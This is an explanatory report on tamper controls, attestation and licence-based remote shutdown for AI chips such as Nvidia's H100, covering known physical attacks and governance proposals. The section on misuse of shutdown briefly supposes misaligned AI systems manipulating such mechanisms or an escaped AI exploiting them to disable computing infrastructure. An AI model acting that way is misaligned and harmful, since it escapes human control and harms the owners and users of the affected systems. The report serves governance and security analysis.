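# Tamper-Evident and Remote-Shutdown Mechanisms in AI Chips: Security Benefits and the Risk of Misuse

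## What tamper evidence and remote shutdown do in an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of the powerful ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) used by the thousand in data centres, and most of those come from Nvidia. Manufacturers can build two kinds of control into such a chip. Tamper controls make it harder to interfere with the chip unnoticed, and remote shutdown lets someone elsewhere stop the chip or slow it down. Together they can protect valuable software and make a stolen chip useless. But anyone who gains control of the shutdown mechanism, or blocks the signals it depends on, can also switch off computers whose owners have done nothing wrong.

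### From the silicon to the model

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys a server with eight AI chips and rents it to a firm that runs a language model. An ordinary processor in the server, the CPU, sends work to the chips. The software is arranged in layers, together called the software stack. The bottom layer is firmware, which is stored on the device, starts the chip and manages its hardware. The operating system and drivers sit above it and let other programs use the chip. The model runs at the top with its data, and its most valuable part is the weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who controls a low layer can often spy on the layers above it, so a thief who alters the firmware may be able to steal the weights without breaking the model's defences.

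Protection therefore starts at the lowest level, with a pair of keys. The manufacturer signs each version of the firmware with a private key, a secret number that it keeps to itself. A matching public key lets anyone check a signature but not create one. At the factory, the manufacturer builds the means of checking signatures into the chip's circuits. This hardware, with its built-in keys, is called the root of trust because the other security checks depend on it. When the Malaysian company switches the server on, each chip checks the firmware's signature before loading it, a process called secure boot. If a technician has swapped in an altered copy, the signature does not match and the chip does not load the firmware.

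Attestation lets someone outside the server check that its chips are genuine and run approved firmware, which secure boot alone does not. The firm that rents the server may want this check before it sends its model weights to Malaysia. The chip signs a short report on its identity and firmware with its own private key, and the firm checks the signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes all of these parts in Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. The scheme works only while the chip's private key stays secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner who can read the key out of one chip can load it into another. The second chip can then answer in place of the first, perhaps from another country.

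### Evidence, resistance and response

Signatures offer little protection against someone who physically has the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's design, are getting cheaper, and so are focused ion beams, which can alter its circuits after manufacture. Manufacturers have several defences against this kind of attack, and it helps to distinguish the terms for them.

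Tamper evidence means that interference leaves a trace. O'Gara and colleagues define it as letting an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, but not preventing one. Tamper resistance makes an attack too expensive for some relevant attackers, though not all. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker can beat. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to interference. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reactions ranging from erasing the secrets on the chip (zeroization) to permanent self-destruction.

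In the Malaysian server, a seal would show a visiting inspector that somebody had opened a chip's casing. A tougher casing would take the intruder longer to open, and the attempt might destroy the chip. If a sensor wiped the private key, the chip could no longer attest to anything.

Tamper evidence helps only if someone inspects the chip and its holder minds being caught. Ansari argues that it is the appropriate standard for governance hardware, rather than absolute tamper-proofing, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. That seems right for a declared data centre with regular visits, but tamper evidence does little about smuggled chips, whose holder has already broken the law. Only tamper resistance and tamper response help there, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found limited evidence in 2024 that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice. Much of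 the existing research, according to O'Gara and colleagues, concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs heavy cooling.

### Three forms of shutdown

The most obvious way to stop a distant chip is to send it a stop command signed by an authorised party. The chip checks the signature and halts. This works only if the command arrives. If thieves carry off the Malaysian server, they can keep the chip running by leaving the network cable unplugged and putting the machine in a room that blocks radio signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives this as the reason for a different design, since nobody has a reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

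The alternative is a deadman's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. This permission is a usage licence, a signed and limited approval for one particular chip, issued by a party called the authoriser. Thieves who disconnect the chip also cut off its supply of licences, so it stops when the last one runs out. This is why most of the detailed proposals for controlling chips in untrusted hands use some version of the deadman's switch. The chip does not need a constant connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a chip can verify a licence entirely offline, with renewals that arrive during occasional connections or by physical delivery.

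A deadman's switch is slow, though. If the authoriser changes its mind on Monday and the chip has permission until Friday, the chip runs until Friday. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar distinction in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which recommends research on licensing but adds that it "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability". That is a fair description of a licence already on the chip, but the authoriser can still stop the chip later by declining to renew.

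Shorter licences let the authoriser stop chips sooner, but they also give the owner less time to fix a fault before the chips stop. A network failure leaves chips running if they stop only on command, but a deadman's switch eventually stops every chip that the failure cuts off, including lawful ones (those whose owner, location and use comply with the rules). Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore communication or deliver the licences by hand. No licence length removes the problem, because the chip cannot determine whether licences stopped arriving because of a theft or a network fault.

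The third form is reduced performance, which either a command or an expired licence can trigger. Ansari cites a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU falls to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. At that level, the GPU is practically useless for training a large model. Ansari compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks chip features by licence.

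In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026), with two colleagues at Princeton, argue for finer control than a full shutdown, which they say also halts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They used a simulator of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, and restricted parts of its memory system one at a time. Cutting the capacity of a shared cache (a fast store for data in current use) to an eighth slowed a language model's processing of its prompt by as much as 80%, but barely affected how fast it wrote its answer. Making the same cache take eight times as long to respond slowed the writing of the answer by 80%, with almost no effect on prompt processing.

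These results are simulated, but they suggest that a chip could slow one kind of AI work while barely affecting others. Whether slowing is enough depends on the purpose. It can give people time to investigate a model that is behaving strangely. It is less effective against a smuggler, who can still use a chip running at a fifth of its speed and can try to get five times as many.

### Who wants these controls

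Owners mostly want the tamper controls. An AI developer's model weights may be its most valuable property, and according to CNAS, the H100's protections cannot hold off an attacker with physical access, such as a dishonest employee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for defending AI systems against very capable attackers, asks chip providers to use anti-tamper technology through design, manufacturing and integration, because someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other protection. Some consumer devices already have similar protection. CNAS gives the example of the Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks that helps deter theft by keeping illegitimate firmware and operating systems from running.

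Governments worry instead about smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but officials have had little way of knowing who holds a chip once it has left the exporter. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that analysts claim up to 1.5 million GPUs have been smuggled.

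On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud providers outside the US that rent out its GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which had been largely optional. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider compliance push. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* describes the tool as software that operators use to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US government audits. This verification does not include any ability to shut the GPUs down.

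*The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and proposes that governments require new chips to attest securely to their location in order to function, so a chip that failed the location check would shut down. Buyers could also benefit from location checks. CNAS argues that combining them with licensing might let firms sell chips to countries that would otherwise face stricter export restrictions because of smuggling.

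Other researchers want a way to halt dangerous AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch" and asks, among many other questions, whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include firmware-based licensing. One of these includes both, and two of the eight include neither. The paper also describes a much cruder last resort. If every chip sits in a monitored facility, the operator can cut the power to the building. A shutdown built into the chip therefore matters most where no trusted person can reach the building's power supply. Petrie similarly bases his case on the fact that chips end up in places with limited oversight.

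Politicians also use "kill switch" to mean a way to shut down AI models, not chips. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports on a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI models that cost $100 million or more to train to be throttled or fully shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. A developer could presumably comply by turning off its own servers, with no special feature in the chips.

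### Turning the switch against its owners

The central objection to remote shutdown is that someone other than the regulator could trigger it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe a scheme in which a component on the chip holds a digital certificate that the regulator renews periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip stops or slows down. They warn that malicious actors could manipulate such a mechanism to disable computing infrastructure, as might misaligned AI systems (systems with aims their developers did not intend). They expect substantial financial losses in some cases and danger to human safety in others. Shutting down the Malaysian server, for example, would cut off all its users, including any hospital whose software depends on it.

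How an attacker would misuse shutdown depends on its form. To misuse a stop command, an attacker needs to obtain the signing key or deceive whoever holds it. With a deadman's switch, Petrie lists key theft as a way to issue unlimited licences, which defeats the control but keeps chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker would instead destroy every copy of the keys or cut the network for longer than the licences last. The authoriser can stop them by declining to renew the licences. O'Gara and colleagues add that holding such power makes even a well-behaved agency a target.

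Sastry and colleagues think remote shutdown may be warranted, but only "if the expected harm from AI is extremely high", and then only for a specific subset of AI development, such as cases where rapid enforcement is particularly valuable. This limit is sensible, but rapid enforcement would be most valuable against a capable AI system that had escaped its developers' control, and such a system would also be the adversary best placed to find and use the shutdown mechanism. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes the same concern in its research agenda, under the question of how to keep a misaligned AI from shutting off other AI activities.

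In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called this kind of enforcement highly speculative and said its feasibility was unproven. In 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because it concentrates leverage in a way that many states will find unacceptable.

### Tamper controls without a shutdown

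A chip can have tamper controls without remote shutdown. It can check its firmware, attest to its identity and wipe its keys when somebody opens the casing, and still give no outsider a way to stop it. The risk that Sastry and colleagues describe is therefore not an argument against tamper controls themselves, and an owner who only wants to protect a model can use them without accepting that risk.

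A remote shutdown without tamper controls is easy to defeat because the person who wants to defeat it has the chip. If the licence check is in firmware and the chip will load any firmware, the holder can load a version without the check. If the holder can reset the meter that counts how much of a licence the chip has used, the licence never runs out. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has traditionally protected users from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker. A government that wants a dependable shutdown therefore has to ask for strong tamper controls too.

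In practice, tamper controls and remote shutdown are somewhat linked, because secure boot accepts any firmware with the right signature. A manufacturer that can sign updates could, in principle, sign one that adds a licence check, and the chip would load it as genuine. An owner who wants tamper controls without remote shutdown therefore has to consider who holds the signing key and who decides when to install updates.

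## Nvidia's data-centre GPUs: how existing tamper controls protect software

Nvidia holds the signing key for its data-centre GPUs. So far it has built their tamper controls mainly for customers who run valuable software on other people's machines. The controls took their present form in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and Nvidia has extended them in the two generations since, Blackwell and Rubin. None of the controls relies on remote shutdown, so these chips are a good test of how much tamper controls can do without it.

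The firm that rents the Malaysian server can encrypt its model on disk and in transit over the internet. But the chips have to work on the decrypted model, and whoever controls the server could try to copy the weights while they are decrypted. Confidential computing addresses this gap by protecting data and code while a processor is using them. It keeps them inside an area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that shuts out everyone else, including the machine's administrators. An outsider can use attestation to check that this environment is genuine.

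A GPU cannot protect software alone. Cloud companies usually run each customer's software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. A program called the hypervisor controls these virtual machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in an Nvidia white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, that the GPU's protections need a CPU that can isolate a virtual machine from the hypervisor. Intel's feature for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The GPU then joins the protected virtual machine. Nvidia's release notes list the GPU protections for the H100, H200, H800 and H20. Nvidia designed the last two for sale in China.

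### From power-on to a running model

At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private key into each GPU using fuses, circuit elements that change permanently. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the H100 uses this key. The researchers, at IBM and Ohio State University, pieced the design together from experiments, patents and Nvidia's published driver code, because Nvidia keeps most of the rest secret. In their account, only one security processor inside the GPU can read the key, and Nvidia issues a certificate that ties the key to a genuine chip. A counterfeit GPU, or a program that imitates one, therefore cannot produce the right signature.

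When the server is switched on, a small processor on the GPU starts with code built permanently into the silicon and checks the next piece of firmware before running it. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks that piece. The server's driver then supplies more firmware from ordinary system memory. A hostile operator can alter that memory, so the GPU makes its own copy of the firmware and verifies Nvidia's signature on the copy. These checks block altered firmware, such as a version that secretly sends the model weights elsewhere. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset.

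In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks access that administrators normally have. In ordinary mode, they can read and change many of its registers (small stores that hold settings and status) and read its memory. Gu and colleagues tested the difference by reading every position in the H100's 16-megabyte register window, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, in confidential mode. The researchers could not tell what most of those 1,042 are for, and they ask Nvidia to explain why they have to stay accessible.

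Confidential mode also disables a debugging port and restricts the management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians run a server remotely. The controller can still read basic information about the GPU's health, but not a customer's data. These restrictions stop a malicious administrator from reading the model through a maintenance tool.

Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, because a spy could use them to infer what a program is doing. This complicates at least one idea for governing chips, RAND's licensing proposal. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its arithmetic operations and memory accesses, and that the proposal could adapt those counters to measure how much of a licence a chip has used. In confidential mode, a regulator would need another way to measure use, or a way to read the counters without exposing the program's activity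 to spies.

The GPU then produces an attestation report, which has room for 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. Each measurement is a short mathematical fingerprint that changes if the thing measured changes. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives the report's signing key from its fused secret and from measurements of its firmware, and a certificate signed with the permanent key authenticates this second key.

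A program called the verifier, which can run inside the renter's protected virtual machine, then checks the report:

1. It follows the chain of certificates from the GPU back to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It checks the signature on the report itself.
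4. It downloads the reference values that Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the measurements. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

The report also helps against a rollback attack, in which the operator reinstalls old firmware with a known weakness. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that confidential mode should withstand. Secure boot alone may not catch it, because the old version carries a genuine Nvidia signature. The report identifies the version in use, but an old version would presumably match its own reference values, so either the renter needs a rule about which versions to accept or Nvidia has to withdraw the old values.

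The renter releases the model only at this point. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the usual arrangement, in which Nvidia's attestation service checks evidence from the GPU and the CPU together. If both pass, the renter's decryption key goes into the protected virtual machine. The Malaysian company may have had the encrypted model on its disks for weeks, but it can't use the file without the key. Withholding the key until the machine passes the check keeps a malicious cloud operator from reading the weights.

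The weights still have to travel from the CPU to the GPU over the PCIe connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that devices for recording PCIe traffic are common because engineers use them to debug new hardware. The two processors therefore encrypt what they send with a 256-bit key that they agree on at start-up. A counter changes the encryption for every message, so the same data looks different each time it is sent. Each message also carries a tag that exposes any alteration. If an attacker records a valid message and resends it later, the receiver rejects it because the counter has since advanced. When the job ends, the system destroys the keys and wipes the GPU's protected memory so that the next customer cannot recover the data.

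### Protecting a model that needs many GPUs

Large models do not fit on one GPU, and for some time this was a serious weakness in Nvidia's protections. Gu and colleagues could test only one H100 at a time because their system did not support confidential mode across several. Hopper has a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one protected virtual machine, but data passes between them unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic. It adds that equipment for reading NVLink is probably hard to get because the technology is proprietary. That difficulty offers some protection against a dishonest technician but little against an intelligence agency.

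Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first system to extend confidential computing to a whole rack, with encryption on every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia announced the rack in January 2026 and now lists it as in full production. Claims that Nvidia cannot protect a model spread over many GPUs are therefore out of date. A rack is still far smaller than a large training run, which O'Gara and colleagues put at more than 100,000 H100s for frontier developers. Such a run also has to move data between racks, which the protection Nvidia describes for the NVL72 does not cover.

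The protection slows the GPUs only slightly. Nvidia ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a server with its Blackwell Ultra chips, with confidential mode on and off. Turning it on cut the output of each GPU by between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. Only two of the fourteen combinations tested reached the 98% of normal performance that Nvidia advertises. Even so, the largest slowdown is modest compared with the benefit of keeping a valuable model secret, and many developers would presumably accept it without any regulation.

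O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links could also verify which chips a developer has connected and, if regulators authorised it, limit how many can work together. A link that accepts only chips with the right keys gives some power to whoever issues the keys, and a future design could let the issuer break up a large cluster without shutting down any chips. Nvidia presents its encryption only as protection for customers.

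### Where the protection stops

Confidential computing keeps a model secret but does not guarantee that it will keep running. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial-of-service attacks from the threats it covers, such as an operator cutting a customer's network access or disconnecting the GPU's power. Gu and colleagues describe the same limit. The Malaysian company can stop the renter's model at any time, even if it can never read the model. So these controls would not protect anyone from the misuse of a remote shutdown either.

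Some information also leaks while the system is running. Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. On the route that carries most of the GPU's management traffic, the contents of commands were encrypted but much of the information around them was not, so a hostile operator could see which operations were under way and might be able to reorder or repeat some of them. On another route, the time a transfer took partly revealed its size. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. They did not extract a model, and the leaks look like flaws that Nvidia can repair.

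More worryingly, Gu and colleagues could not examine the most important route. The weights and the user's data travel through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts are closed-source, so they could only describe how the protection ought to work there. A customer can verify that its GPU runs exactly the firmware that Nvidia approved, but has to trust Nvidia that the firmware is sound.

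The dependence on the CPU is an even bigger problem. The protected virtual machine holds the model before the GPU receives it and has full authority to configure the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore also undermines the GPU's protection, however well Nvidia has designed the chip.

### The physical attacks of 2025

CNAS had warned of physical attacks, and in October 2025 researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed one, TEE.fail, that works on recent Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that they extracted secret keys, including attestation keys, from the processors' trusted execution environments. The attacker needs physical access to the server, but the equipment uses off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $1,000.

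Nvidia's attestation failed too, because it relies on the protected virtual machine. The researchers showed that an attacker with the stolen keys could run AI workloads without protection, so a customer could receive a convincing report and send its model to an exposed machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview on an Ethereum research forum, describes how the researchers forged an Intel report with nonsense measurements that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The overview puts the time needed at about fifteen minutes.

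Two attacks earlier in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected only systems with an older type of memory, so customers could avoid them by buying newer servers. TEE.fail affects newer servers too. According to the forum overview, it cannot be patched on Intel's processors because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory.

The CPU makers did not promise a fix. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations, as it did for a different physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. The researchers told Nvidia in June 2025, and Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that Nvidia had acknowledged the problem and was preparing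 a statement.

These replies are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's stated goals. In August 2025, two months before the disclosure, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks" among the aims of confidential mode, meaning that a device inserted into a connection, such as PCIe or the server's DDR memory, should not be able to leak data or code. But DDR memory is on the CPU side of the system, and the CPU makers exclude this kind of attack. A customer who relied on Nvidia's white paper would expect a protection that neither Intel nor AMD offers.

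How much this matters depends on who has the server. A renter is worried about a few dishonest people at a cloud company, and guards, cameras and vetted technicians can keep most of them away from the hardware. Attestation still protects the renter against remote attackers, who are the majority. A government that wants to know what a smuggler is doing with a chip is much worse off, because the smuggler owns the building, can take as long as necessary, and $1,000 is trivial next to the price of an AI server. Current attestation is therefore a weak basis for controlling a hostile holder, though it provides useful evidence about a cooperative one.

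### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence uses the same attestation to keep track of large numbers of GPUs. Nvidia described it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves. A small program on each server, called the agent, sends readings on power use, temperature, workload, connection health, configuration and errors to a website that Nvidia hosts. There the operator can see the whole fleet and view the GPUs by physical or cloud location. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this could help against smuggling, but that an optional tool would be easy for smugglers to avoid.

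Fleet Intelligence included integrity checks by the time Nvidia made it generally available in 2026. Every day, or on demand, its agent collects a GPU's signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The checks work on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper. The many H100s already in use are Hopper chips, so Fleet Intelligence can monitor their temperature but cannot confirm cryptographically that they are genuine and unaltered.

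The operator installs the agent, can inspect its source code, and can write sample output to a local file to see what it collects. Nvidia runs the service that receives the data. Neither can use the tool to switch off a GPU, because the agent only reads data. Nvidia says the software cannot modify a GPU's configuration or operation, and in the same announcement it denied that its GPUs contain kill switches.

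In November 2026, Nvidia decided to require cloud providers outside the US to use the tool. This took the choice away from the providers but gave the agent no new power over the chips. If a provider stops reporting, Nvidia's response would presumably have to be commercial, such as refusing to sell it more GPUs. A gap in the reports can still be a useful warning. If 2,000 GPUs in one data centre stop reporting on the same night, somebody should ask where they are. The cause may only be a network fault, but because the tool cannot disable anything, a mistaken suspicion would lead to awkward questions for the provider without shutting down its business.

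### How much power Nvidia already has

Nvidia can use its signing key to change what its chips do, but only with some help from their operators. Gu and colleagues found that part of the H100's firmware comes bundled with the driver and loads each time the GPU starts. A licence check in that firmware would therefore reach the Malaysian server only when somebody installed the new driver. The server's operator could keep the old driver, but it would miss later security fixes, and customers who insist on current firmware might take their models elsewhere. Refusing the update would therefore become harder over time.

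Revocation is more immediate. The standard check queries Nvidia's service to see whether the company has revoked a GPU's certificate, and a careful renter will not send its model to a GPU that fails it. The GPU still works for anyone who does not ask for attestation, so this is not a remote shutdown, but the commercial effect could be similar for a cloud company that mainly sells confidential computing. An outage of Nvidia's checking services could also keep new confidential jobs from starting. It should not interrupt running jobs, because attestation typically happens once, at start-up.

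Genuine chips can also fail attestation. To avoid replacing whole GPUs, Nvidia repairs certain Hopper chips by permanently turning off faulty sections of their memory. Nvidia warned in an advisory that the repair alters the measurements in the attestation report, and that with some driver versions a repaired GPU can fail attestation even though nobody has tampered with it. At present, a failure produces an error message, but if the chip needed a passing report to keep running, the repair could shut down a lawful chip.

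## Usage licences checked by chip firmware

Nvidia could probably add remote shutdown to many of its existing data-centre GPUs with a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a deliberately minimal design in which the updated chip would stop working unless it had an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie guessed that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, the scheme could be running within a year, compared with two to four years for a version built into the circuits.

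The idea is called offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues credit it to a report that Kulp and others published at RAND in January 2024. That same month, CNAS (2024) described a similar "operating license" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Petrie added a design specific enough for others to look for flaws in it.

### The licence exchange

A licence in Petrie's design is a small file. His example allows one chip 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, the licence lasts just under a week. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to catch tampering with one.

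One version of the exchange uses a nonce, a number that the chip generates for a single use. Petrie offered this in 2024 as a fallback for chips that lack secure memory, then made it the main method of his 2025 off-switch design. In the Malaysian server, it would go like this:

1. When the server starts, each chip has a usage allowance of zero. The chip generates a random nonce, and the cloud company sends it to the authoriser.
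2. The authoriser decides whether the company may use the chip. If so, it signs a licence that contains the nonce and returns it. If the company already has approval, software can do this immediately.
3. The chip's firmware checks the signature with the authoriser's public key, and checks that the nonce in the licence is the one it has just generated.
4. If both checks pass, the firmware adds the licensed amount to the allowance and the chip starts work.
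5. The allowance falls as the chip computes. At zero the chip halts, and the exchange starts again with a new nonce.

### Why an old licence does not work twice

If the company saves last week's licence and loads it again when the allowance runs out, the chip will reject it, because the chip has since generated a new nonce and the old licence contains the old one. A signature check alone would accept the licence, since its signature is still genuine. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. Petrie calculated in 2025 that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching any earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. This depends on the nonces being random. An attacker who could make the generator repeat a nonce could reuse the licence that contains it.

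In Petrie's 2024 default design, each licence for a chip has a higher ID number than the last, and the chip rejects any licence whose number is not above the highest it has used. The design uses these numbers instead of a nonce, so owners can collect licences in advance and store them on the machine. This is useful after a power cut, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. A data centre with stored licences could restart at once, whereas one that relied on nonces would first need fresh approval for thousands of chips.

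Owners can stockpile numbered licences and keep computing after the authoriser stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the authoriser require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. That would keep stockpiles small, but in an emergency chips could still run until their stored licences ran out. The nonce version is therefore better for emergencies, though worse for lawful owners.

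The numbered version also needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite. With ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the record of used licences, use another licence, and restore the copy so that the licence could be used again. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the restored copy would still have a valid signature. Petrie proposes recording used licences in spare fuses, like those that hold the GPU's permanent key, and guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need licences of about 18 days to last five years. Restarts would also use up licences, so in practice each licence would have to last longer. A shortage of fuses could therefore make shutdown slower on existing chips, which a firmware update is meant to reach.

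### Keeping out older firmware

Nvidia's older firmware has no licence check, but secure boot alone would still accept it. A smuggler who uses the chips privately has no renter to insist on newer firmware, so the chip itself has to reject the older firmware.

Rollback protection stops a chip from loading firmware older than a minimum version, which the chip stores in memory that can only count upwards. Petrie calls this mechanism a ratchet. On chips already sold, somebody has to advance the ratchet when installing the licensing update, and Petrie wants the chip to attest that it has been advanced.

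A ratchet does not fix a flawed firmware release on a chip that never installs a later one. Suppose version 10 has a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check, and version 11 fixes it. Once a chip installs version 11 and advances the ratchet, its owner can no longer use the flaw. But an owner who wants to avoid the licences can stay on version 10, and Petrie accepts that this owner could exploit the flaw indefinitely. The authoriser cannot force the owner to update by withholding licences, because the chip no longer needs them.

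Getting the first update onto existing chips is also difficult. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases under US export rules. These measures would probably work on a cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but they would do very little about chips that smugglers already have. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a "pause button" that governments could press long after a chip's sale, but expects manufacturers to include the capability in future hardware, probably under a regulation or treaty. That seems a more realistic way to control chips in hostile hands than updating existing ones.

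### RAND's fallback to 1%

The RAND proposal covers a wider range of designs than Petrie's. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, divide it into licences, meters and "throttling actions", meaning what the chip does without a valid licence. The meter could count running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles and so applies equally to all work, whereas a meter on the links between chips would mostly affect people who train or run models across many chips, not someone using a single chip.

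A selective meter is attractive for limiting large training runs, but the owner must not be able to falsify it. Ansari considers the H100's existing counters the weakest option against a determined adversary, because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

Petrie's chip halts when its allowance runs out, while RAND's slows to 1% of its computing performance, so 10,000 unlicensed chips could do at most the work of 100 licensed ones. A smuggler could not realistically make up for that by buying more chips. For a lawful owner, the slowdown is little better than a full halt. Technicians could presumably still run diagnostics and save unfinished work, but a company that serves customers from those chips would have to suspend its service until the licences arrived.

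RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, which Ansari calls commercially viable. Intel offered customers signed, chip-specific licences to unlock features already present in its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors, either permanently or with metered charges for use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs* describes how the customer supplied a key certificate and an activation licence to unlock a feature on one particular processor. This is close to Petrie's rule that each licence names a single chip.

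An AI chip would lose nearly all its functions without a licence, whereas a Xeon without one still worked as an ordinary processor and lacked only some extras, such as built-in accelerators for particular tasks.

Intel also seems to have given up on the product. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel archived the code in November 2025, and concludes from the missing software support and documentation that the initiative is over. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that Xeon 6 processors lack the feature, and gives its unpopularity as the likely reason. On Demand is therefore decent evidence that the technology can work, but it gives little reason to expect customers to accept it. Buyers of AI chips would have more to object to, because they would not get a cheaper chip and someone else could disable the one they had.

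### What the scheme gains from existing hardware

Petrie's design needs firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 lists firmware verification and rollback protection. Rollback protection requires a secure place to store the minimum firmware version, so Petrie infers that the chip also has the secure memory, although he could not tell how much of it is free.

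If he is right, Nvidia would not have to redesign the chip or wait for a new generation. The authoriser could also start issuing licences early and keep the same format and approval process when better hardware arrived. Early experience would be valuable because nobody has run a licensing office for millions of AI chips. If approvals take too long, it would be better to find out while the scheme covers a few thousand chips.

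Petrie thinks a regulator should make the licensing decisions, because a chipmaker might not want the bad publicity of refusing its own customers. The chipmaker's servers could still distribute the licences. For chips without an internet connection, the owner could apply by email.

Ansari's 2026 ratings are broadly consistent with Petrie's optimism about simple versions. Ansari rates licensing that builds on existing commercial security as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A version that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips still needs research and development.

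### A single check to defeat

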